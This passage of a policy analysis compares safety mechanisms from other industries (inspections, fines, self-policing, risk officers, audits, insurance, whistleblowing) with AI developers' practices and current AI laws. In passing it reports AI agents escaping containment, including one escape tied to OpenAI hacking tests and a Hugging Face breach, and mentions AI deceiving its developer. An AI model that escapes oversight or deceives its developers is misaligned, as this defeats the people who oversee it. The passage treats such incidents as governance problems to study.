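Better evidence of fading comes from a program in which OSHA gave priority to workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with otherwise similar ones just below it. Those just above it were 22.7 percentage points more likely to get a planned inspection. From the difference in later injuries, Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 cases of lost or restricted work per 100 full-time workers, or about 20%. In the published version of the paper, the effect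 appeared only in the calendar year after the inspections.

Employers supplied these injury figures, though, and if inspections led them to record more of their injuries, that could hide a lasting improvement. The California study used random selection and a more reliable measure of injuries, so it seems more likely that the benefit lasts several years, at least at small companies doing dangerous work.

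Research suggests that the first safety inspection of a workplace achieves the most. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, cite earlier findings that inspectors recorded about half as many violations on their second visit as on their first, and that the number fell little on later visits.

OSHA's records probably understate how often companies leave hazards unfixed. Of 942,193 violations at manufacturers between 1992 and 2012, OSHA classed only 1.5% as repeats and about 0.4% as failures to fix an earlier problem. Mendeloff and colleagues found much higher rates for some rules when they looked only at later inspections by inspectors trained to spot the problem. A panel of inspectors once estimated that they would catch over 80% of missing machine guards but only 20% to 50% of most other violations.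 If inspectors catch a hazard 20% of the time, a company that never fixes it will go uncited for it in about four inspections out of five.

Companies may also fix only what the inspector found. *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety* (Fan, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,965 listed US manufacturers. Those with more past violations broke the same rule less often, but broke other rules more often and had more violations overall. Some of the additional violations may have been found because a bad record can attract more inspections. Safety records improved more after heavy fines, and at companies with a certified safety management system.

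AI developers could easily make the same mistake by closing only the route an agent used to escape. OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face breach were much broader, but the agent that escaped in September still got out through a different service.

### Whether inspections need fines behind them

*Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* examined 6,842 large manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a fine, but not after an inspection without one. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* estimates that the reduction from an inspection with a fine fell from 15% in 1979–85 to 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. The plants in this research weren't chosen at random, so the randomized studies are a better guide to the size of the effect, but neither of them separates the effect of the fine from that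 of the visit.

Being inspected and penalized seems to reduce injuries more reliably than the general threat of inspection, according to a research review reported in ISHN's *Study* (2015).

Fines may also be too small. *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (Rosbach, 2020) reports that the Oregon researchers argue the rules fail when paying a nominal fine costs a company less than making its workplace safe. But *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) found that high OSHA fines reduced employment at a plant and made it more likely to close, while low fines increased employment and made closure less likely.

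AI developers don't face anything like a surprise factory inspection. The nearest equivalent is the outside assessors OpenAI has invited to work inside the company. A regulator might also achieve less at an AI developer than at a small factory, since Mendeloff and Gray found that OSHA inspections had no preventive effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. OSHA's inspectors also check for known hazards against written rules, while much of the danger from AI agents is new.

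### Industry self-policing

Companies in an industry sometimes agree to police each other, partly because the public blames all of them when one has an accident. The US chemical industry's trade association started such a program, Responsible Care, in 1989, when the industry's reputation was poor. Members adopted shared codes of conduct but faced no penalty for breaking them.

Michael Lenox studied 1,500 chemical companies, adjusting for plant size and products. Members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain unless members face explicit penalties.

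*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why industry self-regulation programs fail. The worst polluters may be the most eager to join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Members can reduce their efforts once they have the label. Because a good reputation benefits the whole industry, each company would prefer the others to pay for it.

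A voluntary program can also look effective when it isn't. Members of one OSHA program have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but Levine points out that a company needs a below-average rate to join. Suppose 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the program's methods, which have no effect. After two years, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only they can become members. The program will then seem to have reduced its members' injuries.

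American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers', and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut a plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little result. After the shutdown, it took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

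Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors in the years after INPO began. But every operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO is therefore plausible evidence that self-policing can work when a regulator backs it, while Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure alone was too weak.

AI developers' joint efforts so far look more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, than like INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and good practice, but it doesn't punish members. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties either. Copying INPO would be harder in AI, because most nuclear operators of the 1980s had local monopolies and could share their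 mistakes without losing customers to each other.

### A safety team that can stop a release

A safety team can prevent harm only if its findings change what the company does. The people who want to launch a product usually control its schedule, so they can easily put off acting on a warning from someone without authority. If a safety officer can stop a release, the launch team has to persuade someone who gains nothing from launching sooner.

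Banks provide some of the best evidence. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength and independence of risk management at large US banks, partly by whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. But cautious banks may be more willing to appoint powerful risk officers, so appointing one might achieve little at a reckless bank.

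This kind of authority can fail if leaders overrule the team, as FAA managers did with their own technical experts on the 737 MAX. It can also fail if the team reports to the executive whose launch it is supposed to check, or if the team keeps its formal powers but loses the staff and computing power it needs to use them.

OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, but a committee of its board can halt a release. When the company restructured in 2025, it made commitments about this committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so weakening the committee would be harder than changing an ordinary company policy. At Anthropic, a trust and the executive who oversees AI risk also provide some independent authority. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no comparably clear power to stop a release at Google or xAI.

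Leaders are sometimes right to overrule a safety team, since the team can be wrong. A company could still make this harder by requiring them to send written reasons to independent directors. That would leave a record that outsiders could use to judge the decision after an accident.

A protected safety budget helps only if it grows with the company. The computing power that OpenAI promised for safety in 2023 was a fixed amount. A fixed share of each year's computing power would work better, but only if an outsider checked what the company counted as safety work.

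### Reports of near misses and protection for whistleblowers

Serious accidents are rare, so a company that learns only from accidents learns slowly. Near misses are much more common and often have the same causes. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. NASA runs the system because workers would be less willing to report mistakes to the FAA, which can punish them.

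The reporting system covers all of American aviation, so it is hard to tell how many accidents it has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show this, because it can rise when people trust the system more. AI developers that are better at detecting incidents could also report more of them, which would distort comparisons between developers.

Employees also tell regulators about problems. Complaints, usually from workers or their representatives, prompted 31% of the 212,397 inspections of manufacturers that Mendeloff and colleagues counted. But only 10% of complaint inspections covered the whole workplace, compared with 71% of planned ones, so inspectors responding to a complaint mostly find the hazard that the worker already knew about.

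Factory workers have an obvious reason to complain about hazards, because they are in danger themselves. At an AI developer, most of the potential victims are outsiders, and employees who own shares may lose money if they expose a problem. Legal protection is therefore probably more important in AI than in a factory, though it can't remove this conflict of interest.

Publicity may help too. *Nothing to fear* (Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues) cites research showing that safety violations and fines increased at listed companies' local sites after a local newspaper closed. Fewer violations should come to light when there are fewer reporters, so the increase probably reflects worse conduct.

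Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblower policies, and California law now protects some AI employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers. But the law doesn't clearly protect someone who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed was partly about such communication.

### What highly reliable organizations do

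In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organizations" treated small errors as signs of a larger problem, trained constantly, and kept spare staff and equipment. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing.

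Aircraft carriers show that an organization can be safe even when many of its people are inexperienced. Much of a carrier's crew is very young, and many sailors leave every year, but newcomers repeatedly practice routines that are far older than they are. A fast-growing AI company also takes in many newcomers, but it has no long-established routines to teach them.

The organizations in this research were chosen because they had succeeded, and others may have had the same habits and still suffered disasters. The research also can't show which of the habits matter.

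Haga and colleagues used machine learning to measure how much executives at listed US companies talked about innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork when answering analysts' questions. They treated more of this talk as a sign of a stronger corporate culture. Between 2002 and 2018, companies with stronger cultures by this measure had fewer safety violations, lower fines and lower injury rates. These companies also spent more on safety, so some of the benefit may have come from that spending rather than from shared values. Executives may also talk about integrity without their companies practicing it.

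A strong culture can also have the wrong priorities. Haga and colleagues blame BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster on a culture focused on profit. They also cite a finding that strong cultures make a company's performance steadier in calm markets, but less so when conditions change quickly. This is worrying for AI developers, whose conditions do change quickly.

The same researchers report that their earlier work linked founder chief executives to worse workplace safety records. This is more direct evidence about safety than the research on founders and fraud, and is consistent with it. But they also found that safety was better under powerful chief executives in general, so a leader's power alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

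Companies can't create a safety culture by copying its visible parts. NVIDIA's safety framework describes regular drills, but a drill achieves little if staff expect trouble for delaying real work. OpenAI now requires staff to pause work if they can't quickly rule out a serious alert, a rule that a highly reliable organization might have. The rule will matter most on the day before a big launch, when an engineer has to believe that nobody will punish a pause. Employees learn whether to believe this by watching what happens to colleagues, which takes time. A company may also lose customers by pausing work, a risk that a navy doesn't face when it cancels a landing.

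### How executives' pay affects safety

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose that price and the share's current value are both $100, and a risky decision would make the share equally likely to be worth $50 or $150. Shareholders would gain nothing on average. But the executive would make $50 if the share rose and lose nothing if it fell, so the decision would raise the option's average payoff from zero to $25.

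*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* tested whether giving chief executives equity incentives to take risks affects employees, using data on 1,916 listed US companies between 2000 and 2018. It measured these incentives by how much a chief executive's wealth would rise if the company's share price became more volatile. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 6.7% more workplace violations, including breaches of labor law as well as safety rules. Companies with stronger incentives seem to have cut spending and given employees more work.

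In 2005 a new accounting rule made options less attractive to companies for reasons unrelated to safety, and violations fell as companies used fewer options. This makes it fairly likely that options cause some violations, though not many, and that the link between the two doesn't arise only because careless companies prefer to pay in options. The average company had about 0.4 recorded violations a year, so 6.7% more would be roughly one extra violation every 37 years. The link was weaker when directors were less busy and could watch the chief executive more closely.

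Replacing options with shares would remove some of the incentive to gamble, because shareholders lose money when the share price falls. It wouldn't make executives consider harm to people outside the company. Safety bonuses could do that, but a bonus for having few incidents also rewards people for hiding them. Members of Anthropic's trust don't have these incentives because they have no financial stake in the company, but its executives do own shares.

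### Liability and insurance

Insurance can improve safety if careful companies pay lower premiums. The insurer then has a reason to find out which precautions work, and the company is rewarded for taking them immediately, even if the disaster they guard against never comes.

Whether this works depends on how much of the harm the insurer covers. In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. An insurer that covers the first $1 billion saves $10 million in expected claims, so any discount it can afford is too small to pay for the precaution. An insurer that covers the whole $10 billion saves $100 million and could offer a large enough discount. For harms well above the $20 billion or so that Trout thought commercial insurers could cover, ordinary insurance can't provide enough incentive.

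Insurance can make a company less careful. An insured company no longer loses its own money in an accident, and if every developer pays the same premium, it gains nothing from preventing one. Insurers competing for customers may also offer cheap policies without checking developers' safety practices closely. And developers won't buy much insurance if they expect courts to hold them responsible for little of the harm they cause.

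The evidence that insurance prices improve safety is only indirect. Caskey and Ozel found that pressure to meet profit forecasts did less harm to safety where injuries raised insurance costs more. Mendeloff and colleagues note that small companies are partly shielded from the pressure of insurance costs because their premiums respond less to their own injuries.

An insurer would have to judge an AI developer's precautions directly, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of past accidents that car insurers use to set prices. It would need to see records of near misses, know which training runs and tests the company monitors, and check whether agents can escape. It would also need the right to raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company's practices got worse. An insurer that had asked OpenAI for a list of unmonitored work might have noticed the hacking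 tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Independent audits

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they check chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

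This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit matter, but pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI system. An AI auditor would need access to unreleased models, the company's own use of them, its monitoring logs and its staff. It would also need the right to publish findings the company dislikes. An auditor that sees only a finished model shortly before release will miss failures like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests of models that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

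METR's work on the Hugging Face breach and on Anthropic's risk report suggests that outside checks can correct what developers say about themselves. But both companies gave METR access voluntarily, and evaluators that depend on a company's permission have a reason to soften their criticism.

### Legal duties at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

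SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable but lets the developer decide how much to promise. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law also covers few near misses. If an AI system escapes without hurting anyone, the escape generally counts as a critical incident only if the system deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify.

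New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The revenue threshold in both laws spares small startups the cost of compliance. It also means the main duties don't apply to a company in its first years, when its routines are least settled, even if it trains a very capable model.

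The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can show that they comply. Signatories agree to maintain a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it.

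The European Commission can demand information and test models itself, which makes it the closest thing to an AI inspector. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The size of these penalties matters because delays are expensive. By the earlier estimate, shortening tests by two weeks could add about $1.4 billion to Anthropic's revenue in the next quarter. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.1% of that. If Anthropic's annual revenue were four times its third-quarter figure, the EU's maximum would be about $2 billion, which would outweigh the added revenue only if the company thought it had at least a 70% chance of paying the penalty in full. Damage to its reputation could add to the cost of a violation.

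There is little enforcement to learn from yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework, which shows how vague wording can protect a company even when its promises are legally binding. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

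### How strong the evidence is for each structure

The table ranks the structures by how strong the evidence is that they work, most of it from other industries. A low rank often means that nobody has tested the structure well.

| Structure | Strength of evidence | Main evidence | Position among AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Proven, modest effect | About 9% fewer injuries in two randomized studies | Invited assessors at OpenAI; the EU can test models |
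| Audits by people the company doesn't choose or pay | Proven in one setting | Randomized experiment on factory pollution | No close equivalent; OpenAI and Anthropic invite METR |
| Fines after inspections | Probable, but size uncertain | Estimates from 22% fewer injuries to almost none | Small in California, potentially large in the EU |
| Paying executives with fewer stock options | Probable, small effect | Fewer violations after a 2005 accounting change | Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake |
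| Safety staff with real authority | Plausible | Banks with strong risk officers did better in 2008 | Clearest at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Insurance priced according to safety | Plausible | Indirect evidence from injury insurance | Little sign of it for catastrophic harm |
| Self-policing backed by a regulator | Plausible | INPO, with no comparison group | None |
| Near-miss reporting and whistleblower protection | Plausible | Aviation's reporting system; workers' complaints | Published policies at OpenAI and Anthropic; some legal protection |
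| High-reliability habits and culture | Plausible, hard to copy | Case studies of successes; correlations | Some written rules, little evidence of practice |
| Self-policing without penalties | Evidence against | Responsible Care members improved more slowly | Frontier Model Forum; White House accord |
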